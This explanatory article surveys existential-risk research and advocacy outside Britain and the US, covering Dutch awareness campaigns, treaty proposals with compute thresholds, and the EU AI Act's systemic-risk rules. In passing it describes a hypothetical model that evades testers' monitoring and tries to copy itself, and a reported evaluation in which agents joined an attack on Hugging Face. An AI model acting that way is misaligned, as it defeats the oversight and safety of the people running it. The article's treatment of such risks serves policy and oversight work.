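# Existential-risk research and advocacy outside Britain and the United States

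## What existential-risk research is and where it is done

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could kill every human being, or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off than it might have been. It draws on philosophy, climate science, epidemiology, computer science and agriculture, and its subjects include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field under its present name began in 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, according to *Existential risk*, a reference entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on a website for AI safety researchers. The institute has since closed, but the research centres, laboratories and funders around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area are still the core of the field.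 Groups elsewhere mostly came later, and many disagree with the core about which catastrophe to fear and what to do about it.

### Two definitions and a case that separates them

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local population or all of humankind. Intensity is the severity of the harm, which is endurable if people can recover from it or learn to live with it, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

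A worldwide tyranny that never ended would qualify under the second half of that wording alone, even if it killed no one. Bostrom would not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover.

The companion term, global catastrophic risk, is looser. In 2008 Bostrom and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection by 25 experts, and defined such a risk as one that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, call this the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest. On a web page that accompanied the book, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars would not qualify, but a pandemic that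 killed 10 million or cost 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region escaped untouched. The institute saw no need for an exact line between the two.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed ten million people would be a global catastrophe by the institute's numbers, but in 2002 Bostrom gave nuclear war between the two countries as an example of something that is not an existential risk. He reasoned that it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential, though it might be terminal for the cities attacked. His judgment depends on the prediction that the survivors and the rest of the world would recover. Someone who doubts this could accept his definition and still classify the war as an existential risk. Schuster and Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy* (2021), object to the definition itself, which they think is needlessly strict.

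Usage is even less consistent outside the field. Jehn and colleagues found writers applying "existential risk" to the troubles of a single patient or industry, whereas "global catastrophic risk" almost always carries its 2008 meaning. They recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the name of the field and treat existential risk as the most extreme case of it.

### Why the core ranks extinction, and engineered threats, first

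The core's usual argument starts from the size of the future. If humanity survives, far more people may live after the present generation than have lived so far, and extinction would cancel all those lives as well as ending the current ones. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, rests largely on this thought. In a paper of 2013 Bostrom attached numbers to it. His most cautious figure for the lives still to come was 10^16. Suppose that some project lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, that is, by 10^-8. The expected gain is then

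10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million. On this reckoning a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction beats a certain rescue of a million people. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find by evidence and calculation where money and work do the most good, took up the argument and has paid for much of the field's research.

The multiplication depends on three assumptions. The first is that people who may never be born count for about as much as people already alive. The second is that someone can tell which projects lower the probability at all, even though the claimed effect is far too small to measure. The third is that humanity can get past the danger. If a similar risk returns every century, surviving this one gains only a short extension rather than 10^16 lives.

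Researchers need not be longtermists to work on existential risk. Eight billion people are alive now, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation, even without counting future generations. In two works that Jehn and colleagues survey, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, and his co-authors similarly conclude that near-term benefits alone can justify most measures against global catastrophe, though some need long-term benefits to justify them.

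The second step of the core argument concerns which dangers to work on. Human beings have existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If nature had a one per cent chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of surviving this long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Proponents infer that natural extinction risks must be low, but humans have no such record of surviving technologies that were invented within living memory or are yet to be invented. Bostrom added in 2002 that societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, and that this method fails when the first error leaves no chance to try again.

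The best-known ranking of this kind comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by the blogger MichaelA, reviews Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord put the risk from AI that does not share human aims at about 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has yet foreseen about 1 in 30 each, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage about 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics about 1 in 10,000. His estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, so a funder who accepted both would need strong reasons, such as better or cheaper opportunities, to put most of the money into disarmament.

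These are one person's considered judgements. Ord warned against reading them as objective and thought that each could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. MichaelA, who admired the book, found even that margin surprisingly narrow, and could not tell whether the 1 in 10 estimate covers only an AI system that seizes control or also people who misuse one. Ord still takes the lower-ranked risks seriously, and in *The Precipice Revisited* he reviews climate change and nuclear weapons as two of four of the biggest risks, alongside pandemics and AI.

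### What a count of the literature finds, and what it misses

The best evidence on where the research is done comes from a review by Jehn and colleagues, the first systematic count of the field's publications. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and found 3,437 documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text.

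Many of these had nothing to do with the end of humanity, so the team sifted them by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as alike when they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less the more often other documents cite it. If 200 documents in the collection cite *The Precipice*, two papers that both cite it gain a link of only 1/200, while a shared reference that nobody else cites gives them 1/2. A program then grouped the documents into clusters by the strength of these links. The team dropped documents with a very weak link to the main body or none, and clusters of five documents or fewer. It also removed eight clusters that most of the authors judged irrelevant and three that held hardly anything relevant. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

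Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60 per cent of the publications, and those in Germany, Australia and Canada contributed a substantial further share. Nearly all the remaining authors also work in member states of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The field grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and roughly a quarter of each year's output is about AI. The regular conferences meet almost exclusively in Britain and the United States, so a researcher in Bogotá or Nairobi has to make a long and expensive journey to meet colleagues. Jehn and colleagues suggest creating regional research hubs and setting aside money for people outside the leading countries.

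The ranking of countries is probably right, but the 60 per cent figure describes only the literature found by an English-language search. A Spanish article on *riesgos catastróficos globales* matches neither search phrase unless it has an English abstract that uses one of them. The same goes for work in Chinese, Japanese, Russian or Portuguese. The sifting may then have excluded more of this work. Jehn and colleagues report that roughly half of the documents had no connection to the main group, mostly because their references barely overlapped with it. A paper that responds to a debate in its own language and cites accordingly is likely to be dropped at this stage. The team checked the discarded documents by hand and restored some, but this could not recover papers the search had missed.

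The search has other gaps besides language. Researchers at the University of Helsinki study food shocks large enough to count as global catastrophes, but they don't use either search phrase, and the search missed much of their work. It even missed one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed after a nuclear war. OpenAlex mostly records university affiliations, so it covers professors better than small charities. It also tends to miss policy briefs, newspaper articles and blog posts, which may be most of what a campaign group or advisory body writes.

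Some omissions lower the core's share, however. Much technical research on AI safety appears only on web forums such as the Alignment Forum, where the core is heavily represented. The true Anglo-American share could therefore be above or below 60 per cent. It is more certain that the count understates the variety of the work done elsewhere.

The reviewers also work in the field they describe. Several belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that studies how to feed people when farming fails, or to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Their votes decided which clusters were relevant, which is a reason to treat the field's boundaries as a matter of opinion, though it hardly affects the country figures.

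### Three early researchers outside the core

Individuals in Belgrade, Moscow and Gothenburg were working on existential risk before most of today's organizations existed. Of these, Milan Ćirković in Belgrade arguably did the most to shape the field as a whole. He edited the 2008 volume and is among the field's most prolific authors, and Jehn and colleagues rank him with Bostrom and Ord as one of the three most influential.

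His main contribution concerns the "observation selection effect": people can only observe a past that allowed them to exist. Let P be the probability that a certain kind of disaster strikes in some period, and Q the probability that anyone survives it to keep records. Among the histories that still contain an observer, the share that contain the disaster is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P at one half and Q at one tenth, this comes to about 9 per cent. The disaster happens half the time, but survivors who look at their own past will find it in only one case in eleven. When Q is zero, as with extinction, they will never find it, however likely it was. This weakens the core's argument that natural risks are small, which relies on humanity's long survival. The argument can still hold, but survival alone is not enough to support it. It also needs evidence that does not depend on anyone having survived,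 such as the craters on the Moon. Ćirković also disagreed with the core about AI. In a 2015 paper he criticized the arguments for treating it as an existential risk, and Jehn and colleagues group him with writers who would rather focus on biotechnology or nuclear weapons.

Alexey Turchin, an independent researcher in Moscow, is known for classifying dangers. In 2020 he and David Denkenberger, the engineer who co-founded ALLFED, published a taxonomy of AI catastrophes that distinguishes three stages of AI: narrow AI, which cannot improve itself; young AI, which can; and mature AI, which has improved itself for so long that its abilities far exceed any human's. They found that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each stage, so AI could cause a catastrophe before it becomes superhuman. Turchin has also written books in Russian, which a search for two English phrases is unlikely to find.

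Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, came to the subject from probability theory. In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he criticizes the habit of treating scientific progress as good by default. He argues that researchers should ask in advance whether a line of work could do great harm, and study the answer as seriously as the science. In 2017 he brought existential-risk scholars to Gothenburg for a visiting programme. One result was a 2019 paper on the long-term paths civilization might take, with Baum as first author and Häggström and Turchin among the fourteen authors.

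All three wrote in English for readers in the core and disagreed with it as colleagues. The organizations that followed instead addressed ministries, parliaments, diplomats and the public of their own countries.

### The organizations

MichaelA's *Database of orgs relevant to longtermist/x-risk work* (2021) listed more than 130 organisations around the world. He compiled it quickly and partly from memory. In spring 2023 he noted more groups to add, including a student collective at the French Écoles Normales Supérieures, a Danish think tank on AI called Admond and a Norwegian centre for long-term policy. The table below is far more selective and includes only groups with a distinct position on what should be done.

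| Organization | Place | Founded | Risks covered | Kind of work | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | Stockholm | 2012 | Climate, biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, military AI, asteroids | Reports on international governance | Report, December 2025 |
| Adapt Research | New Zealand | 2015 | Nuclear winter, pandemics, loss of trade | Research and policy advice on island refuges | 2025 |
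| ALLFED | Registered in the United States, staff in several countries | 2017 | Loss of sunlight or of infrastructure | Research on emergency food | Papers, 2025 |
| Concordia AI | Beijing | 2020 | AI | Research, advice, international exchange | 2025 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Amsterdam | 2021 | Mainly AI | Public information, treaty proposals | 2025 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Geneva | 2021 | AI and other global risks | Support for diplomats at the United Nations | 2025 |
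| ILINA Program | Nairobi | 2022 | AI | Research and training for African scholars | 2025 |
| PauseAI | Netherlands, with chapters abroad | 2023 | AI | Protest and lobbying | 2025 |
| SaferAI | Paris | By 2023 | AI | Risk measurement, technical standards | 2025 |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Spain and Latin America | About 2023 | Food shocks, pandemics, AI | Advice on national disaster plans | 2024 |

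Small charities can close without much notice, so the dates in the last column make it likely, but not certain, that a group is still running in late 2026.

A group's listed address is a poor guide to where its people work. The review by Jehn and colleagues gives ALLFED an address in Lafayette, Colorado, so researchers who list it as their affiliation look American wherever they live. The same review gives a Minnesota address for PIBBSS, a research group on intelligent behaviour in nature and society, although Epistea, an organization in Prague, named it in 2023 among the projects it supported. A more sensible test is where a group's people work and whose decisions they try to change. ALLFED meets both criteria for inclusion here, since much of its staff is abroad and it has written studies for particular countries such as Argentina. An American institute whose only presence abroad is a lobbyist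 in Brussels belongs to the British and American core, although its lobbying there is part of the European story. PauseAI is in the table because it began in the Netherlands, although it has since grown well beyond that country.

These groups hold widely different positions. The Dutch campaigners share the core's fear of AI but take it to the public, and want governments to stop or limit the most dangerous development by treaty. Specialists in Paris and Brussels work through the European Union's AI law, and the Simon Institute works through the slower procedures of the United Nations. The Global Challenges Foundation emphasizes other risks. Its latest report, as summarized in a catalogue kept by the World Academy of Art and Science, has separate chapters on climate change and the collapse of biodiversity, and treats AI as a matter of military decision-making. In Spain and Latin America, researchers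 ask civil-protection agencies to add global catastrophes to their existing disaster plans. ALLFED and its partners want countries to prepare foods that can be produced in quantity when soot or ash blocks the sun, and the New Zealanders ask how an island state could keep going after global trade has stopped. Researchers in Asia and Africa also ask what a country can do about catastrophic AI when companies elsewhere build the leading systems, a question the core seldom has to consider.

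## Warning the public and asking for a treaty: campaigns that began in the Netherlands

The Dutch campaign groups, the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam and PauseAI in Utrecht, believe that governments will not act against the danger of extinction until enough voters know about it. The two groups disagree about when a treaty should stop the development of AI.

### The argument for awareness

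Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in May 2021. In its founding post, the organization argued that researchers had understandably put research ahead of explaining it, so most people had never heard of existential risk. It said wider awareness would bring in talent and money, lead to new institutes, and persuade people who already knew of the danger to prioritize it more. It also expected a more diverse field to find more robust responses.

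Voters later became central to the argument. In November 2024 Barten blamed low awareness for the failure of bills such as SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor had vetoed. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" he asked. A press campaign with this aim has to achieve more, because a few good articles might recruit some researchers and donors, but a controversial law needs support from a large part of the electorate.

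The Observatory preferred newspapers and magazines to social media because they leave room for a careful message and readers tend to trust them. It feared that it might have to be sensational to attract attention on social media. Its first target was for at least 25 per cent more articles in major Dutch outlets to use the words "existential risk" in a relevant context by the end of March 2022. If this worked, the Observatory or local imitators would repeat it in other countries.

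Barten soon also wrote for an international readership. TIME's *Otto Barten* page lists four of his articles from February 2023 to November 2024. The Observatory held debates at which AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met journalists and members of parliament. More recently it launched TakeOverBench, a website that collects AI models' scores on tests of potentially dangerous abilities. In comments for the Observatory, Barten announced research into how an AI takeover might happen, which he thinks scientists have hardly studied.

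### What people took from an article or a video

The Existential Risk Observatory has been testing this kind of communication since December 2022. Its *Paper Summary* describes the first experiment, in which Observatory researcher Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each of the ten groups of 50 read or watched one item. The items included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN report of a warning by Stephen Hawking, articles from the American sites Salon and Vox, and two from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

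Before and after seeing an article or video, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction within the next century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. Georgiadis counted someone's awareness as raised if AI newly appeared in their ranking or moved up. By this measure, the items raised the awareness of 26 to 64 per cent of participants, depending on the group, and of 40 per cent on average. The mean probability estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did.

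The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* covers a second round, in April 2023, which tested seven items on 350 Americans. An item from *The Economist* raised awareness in 52 per cent of its group, and two from Fox News did so in about 30 per cent. More participants trusted *The Economist* than Fox, and the Observatory suspects this made the difference. With groups of 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the smaller gaps between outlets could easily be chance. An article Barten wrote for TIME with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about 4 points, while one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who wanted to shut down AI development, raised it by 11.

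The Observatory also asked about a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Its *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share of participants who wanted laboratories to pause rose from 24 to 39 per cent. Support for a government ban, if the laboratories did not act quickly, rose from 22 to 35 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Participants answered the second set of questions in the same survey, and no comparison group read about something else, so some may have named AI only because it was fresh in their minds. The scoring also treated people who dropped AI from their ranking as unchanged, so careless or wavering answers could raise the score but not lower it.

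Neither experiment measured how long the effect lasted. The first summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, and Barten later wrote that about half of his own articles' effect remained. He puts the "average persistent conversion rate" at 22 per cent and the number of people converted at around 1.8 million. He probably inferred the 22 per cent from the earlier research. The total also depends on readership estimates, mostly from circulation figures, which Barten concedes may be too high.

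### A treaty with a trigger

Barten has changed his mind about what the public should ask for. He argued for a pause in TIME in July 2023 and May 2024. In November 2024 he wrote in TIME that many people found a worldwide pause politically unpalatable because the decisive advances might still be far off. The Observatory now proposes a treaty that would halt development only if it came too close to loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

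Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, worked the idea out in detail:

1. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetical operations that it takes to train a model.
2. Developers above the threshold let the institutes test their models at intervals during training, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors can check the developers' security and safety procedures.
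3. The institutes judge whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
4. If it does, the state concerned makes the developer pause.
5. States check compliance by tracking sales and shipments of chips, looking for data centres from a distance and inspecting sites. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, verify who their customers are and report how much they use.

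The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it can work only if both the United States and China take part. They would let the institutes set the threshold. Other proposals range from 10^21 operations to PauseAI's 10^25, the figure also used in the European Union's AI law. Better algorithms need less computing for the same ability, so the institutes would have to revise the threshold regularly.

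Suppose that they choose 10^25, and that a company plans to train a model for 90 days on 10,000 rented chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is

10^4 × (4 × 10^14) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations,

or three times the threshold. The cloud company reports the contract, and an institute starts testing. After 60 days its testers find that the partly trained model evades their monitoring and tries to copy itself to other machines. The company submits a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below an agreed limit, but the institute remains unconvinced, and the government orders a halt. The company may still use the chips for a narrow model, say for climate research. Foreign governments check that it does not resume the forbidden training there or elsewhere.

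That last check is difficult because a busy data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing. Inspections or special features in the chips could reveal more, but Scholefield and colleagues rank these as less feasible than remote monitoring and customs records.

The case also becomes harder if the tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced the risk is acceptable, but also that a pause follows if the institutes determine it is not. A model that nobody can show to be safe or dangerous fails the first condition without triggering the second. Such models may be common, since Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet certify safety, and Barten admits that nobody knows which level of ability would make a takeover possible. The treaty could amount to a pause on everything above the threshold if developers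 must prove safety, but if the institutes must prove danger, they could let through the models they understand least.

In TIME, Barten suggested limiting the risk of loss of control to, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, which he described as the standard for nuclear reactors. But a reactor accident does not threaten everyone. If loss of control meant human extinction, a model at this limit would cause an expected 160,000 deaths a year in a population of eight billion. No existing test could measure a risk this small.

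Countries would also have to trust one another's judgements. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to closely examine only its own country's models, so China would have to accept an American institute's assessment of an American model, and vice versa. In early 2025 China had no official institute, although five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

### PauseAI and the case for stopping first

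PauseAI wants AI development to halt before anyone finds a model on the brink of escaping control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. "I cry every other day," he said in *Safety First*, a WIRED profile (Meaker, 2023).

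PauseAI members demonstrated outside the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023 and outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, lists 16 national chapters: 11 in Europe and one each in the United States, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Nigeria. PauseAI has thus come closer than the Observatory to achieving the 2021 plan for a Dutch campaign to spread from country to country.

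PauseAI also asks more of its supporters. Its volunteers protest, run street stalls and lobby politicians, while Barten's readers need only take in an argument and perhaps vote accordingly. The Observatory depends on editors to print its articles and officials to come to its debates. PauseAI can act without either, but it needs people who care enough to give up their time.

PauseAI's central demand is a pause in developing the most capable models until developers can prove them safe and the public can keep them under democratic control. Its proposed treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues summarize it, would establish an international AI safety agency. The rules would apply above 10^25 operations, but PauseAI would also consider a model's size and whether developers expect it to exceed GPT-4. Developers would have to wait for proof of safety, whereas the Observatory's plan lets them continue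 until an institute objects. This difference would largely disappear if the institutes demanded the same proof.

### Whether alarm leads to a halt

Campaigns like these may also encourage AI development, since someone who hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that it is worth building before anyone else does. Barten thinks that learning how powerful AI could become is often a first step towards worrying about it, but he grants that politicians' interest in this power may also increase the risk. In the Observatory's first experiment, participants did not become more likely to support military involvement in AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because few participants had the power to start a national AI project.

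Critics also fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased software. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a study of three online experiments with 10,800 participants, found no such effect. Another campaigner objected that the Observatory seemed to count new nightmares as success. Barten replied that people have a right to know, and that he had never met anyone who wished they had heard about climate change later.

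A more serious problem is that people may accept the warning and do nothing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people. These results are compatible with the Existential Risk Observatory's, because learning to connect AI with extinction takes much less commitment than joining a campaign. The Observatory conceded in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (December 2025) that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

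In each of its surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans for the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. The share rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in December 2025. It then reached 34 per cent in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, published after the summer of 2026. The last two surveys had 300 participants each, so the ten-point rise between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The level itself is less certain. A commenter on an earlier survey pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and the Observatory does not find the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself.

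Barten had wondered whether awareness would reach a tipping point somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent, as research on other subjects suggests. The recent acceleration fits that idea, but the Observatory explains it more simply, by faster progress in AI and heavy media coverage of a "rogue AI summer". In its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), METR, an American organization that tests AI models, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. If the Observatory is right, incidents probably did more to raise awareness than its own articles. Scholefield and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that people may respond only to concrete harm, and had recommended a system for reporting AI incidents. Campaigns could still influence what governments do after such an incident by having a treaty ready, but by early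 October 2026 the United States and China had not signed one.

Even if they did, either might cheat. The answer in *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a 2025 opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, is that each country hesitates to regulate alone for fear of giving the other an advantage, and a treaty that binds both removes this fear. It does so only if each can detect violations by the other. Let G be what a government expects to gain from secretly breaking the treaty, L what it would lose if others found out, and d the probability that they would. Cheating does not pay if

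dL > (1 − d)G.

If the gain from cheating undetected is nine times the loss from being caught, the chance of detection must exceed 90 per cent, which would be hard to achieve with customs records and satellites. A government that expects the most advanced AI to bring lasting military dominance will consider the gain very high. One that expects to lose control of the system will consider the gain close to zero or negative, and may keep the treaty even when inspections are poor. The campaigners therefore need to convince officials in Washington and Beijing, as well as voters, of the risk of losing control.

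## Working through European Union law

The treaty that the Dutch campaigners want needs the consent of the United States and China. European Union (EU) law needs neither, and it binds even a company in San Francisco once that company sells its product in the EU. Several think tanks in Brussels, Paris, Berlin and Switzerland have therefore built their work around EU law. Press coverage can embarrass a developer, but officials enforcing a law can demand its records, fine it and take its model off a market of about 450 million people. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes the EU in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) as "the best available lever" for overseeing new technologies, though not the only one.

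The rules may also protect people outside Europe. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so the tests and security measures it adopts for the EU benefit everyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spillover the "Brussels effect". The effect is less reliable for outright restrictions, because a company can withhold a model from Europeans and still sell it elsewhere.

### The groups and what they did

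The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act in 2021. The Future of Life Institute, an American organization with staff in Brussels, objected that the draft overlooked systems with many uses, such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy, now writes a fortnightly newsletter on the Act, and the institute runs a website with the text of the law. The Future Society, which began at Harvard and also works in Brussels, proposed in September 2023 that a developer's duties should grow with the capability of its models, and the final law follows the same principle.

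Daniel Privitera, the founder of KIRA, a small policy centre in Berlin, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote about technical safeguards for the Code of Practice, the guide to complying with the Act. SaferAI in Paris rates how well companies manage risk and works on European technical standards. Shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, it helped organize a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

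CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain joined The Future Society in a later appeal to EU heads of government. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and market bans if necessary. They also want it to check for itself what companies report about their computing and test results.

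The Centre for Future Generations calls for a large public laboratory for trustworthy AI, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, and published a blueprint for one in January 2025. It also tracks how the EU enforces its digital laws.

### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI much as the EU regulates lifts or toys, with rules that depended on the intended use. Software for screening job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, and its developer may not know how customers will use it. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the meetings of member states, proposed rules for such systems. The member states agreed on a common position in December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left most of the details to later legislation. In June 2023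 the European Parliament went further and voted to make developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks in the models themselves.

France, Germany and Italy objected that November. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish fact sheets about their models and face no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI rather than in the technology. They also worried about the effect on European developers. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg lobbied against the stricter rules.

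Supporters of rules for models replied that customers cannot find the most serious dangers themselves. A hospital that buys a model to summarize patient records cannot test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or would evade its developer's monitoring. If the law applied only to the hospital, nobody would be required to test for these dangers.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, and only developers of the most capable models have further safety duties. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The three governments thus kept their code, but the law added binding duties and fines. Less than three months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which made its appeal for a European champion less convincing.

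### Extinction as "systemic risk"

The stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition accompanying *Article 51* of the EU AI Act has three parts. The risk must come from the models' high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model.

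This definition does not mention extinction. The concerns behind the definition appear in a recital, a passage that helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. *Recital 110*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, refers to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists help from models with hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Existential-risk researchers had warned of all these for years. Yet the largest disaster the recital describes is a chain reaction that affects an entire city, community or field of activity, far smaller than a global catastrophe.

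The EU's term is both narrower and wider than existential risk. It excludes a nuclear war unrelated to AI, but could include widespread discrimination by a popular model, from which humanity would recover. This breadth probably helped the law pass, since politicians who feared an AI takeover and those who cared about discrimination could support the same text. It also means that the officials monitoring loss of control have many other risks to monitor.

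Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their equipment against attack.

### Working out the threshold

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The usual estimate is

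operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

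6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

or nearly four times the threshold. A smaller version, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to only 6.3 × 10^24. But *Recital 111*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, counts the computing for artificial training data and later fine-tuning as well. If these had taken another 4 × 10^24 operations, the smaller model would have crossed the line too.

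This threshold, like the one in the Dutch treaty plan, needs regular revision, and the same recital calls for it. The Commission may also apply the stricter rules to a model below 10^25 because of its abilities, autonomy or number of users, but this helps only if the Commission notices a dangerous model in time.

### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on what makes a risk assessment good, so independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to provide it. Nearly a thousand participants could comment on the drafts, including the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales from the Spanish-speaking world. The Commission published the final version in July 2025.

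According to CSET, a technology and security centre at Georgetown University, every developer that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The developer estimates how likely and how severe each one is and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that signatories go through these steps before every major decision, including whether to start a large training run. Concern about extinction has thus become a routine obligation for these companies, which must assess loss of control even if their managers find the idea far-fetched.

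However, the company chooses its own acceptable level of risk, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains no numerical limit like the one Barten suggested. It asks signatories to use at least the state of the art in most cases, but the state of the art will be poor if every laboratory's tests for loss of control are poor.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still show by other means that it complies with the law, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

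### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026) describes three steps in enforcement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for enforcement, can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can examine the model, with access to the source code. It can then order safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than 9 billion euros.

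So far the Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, an issue that mainly concerns copyright.

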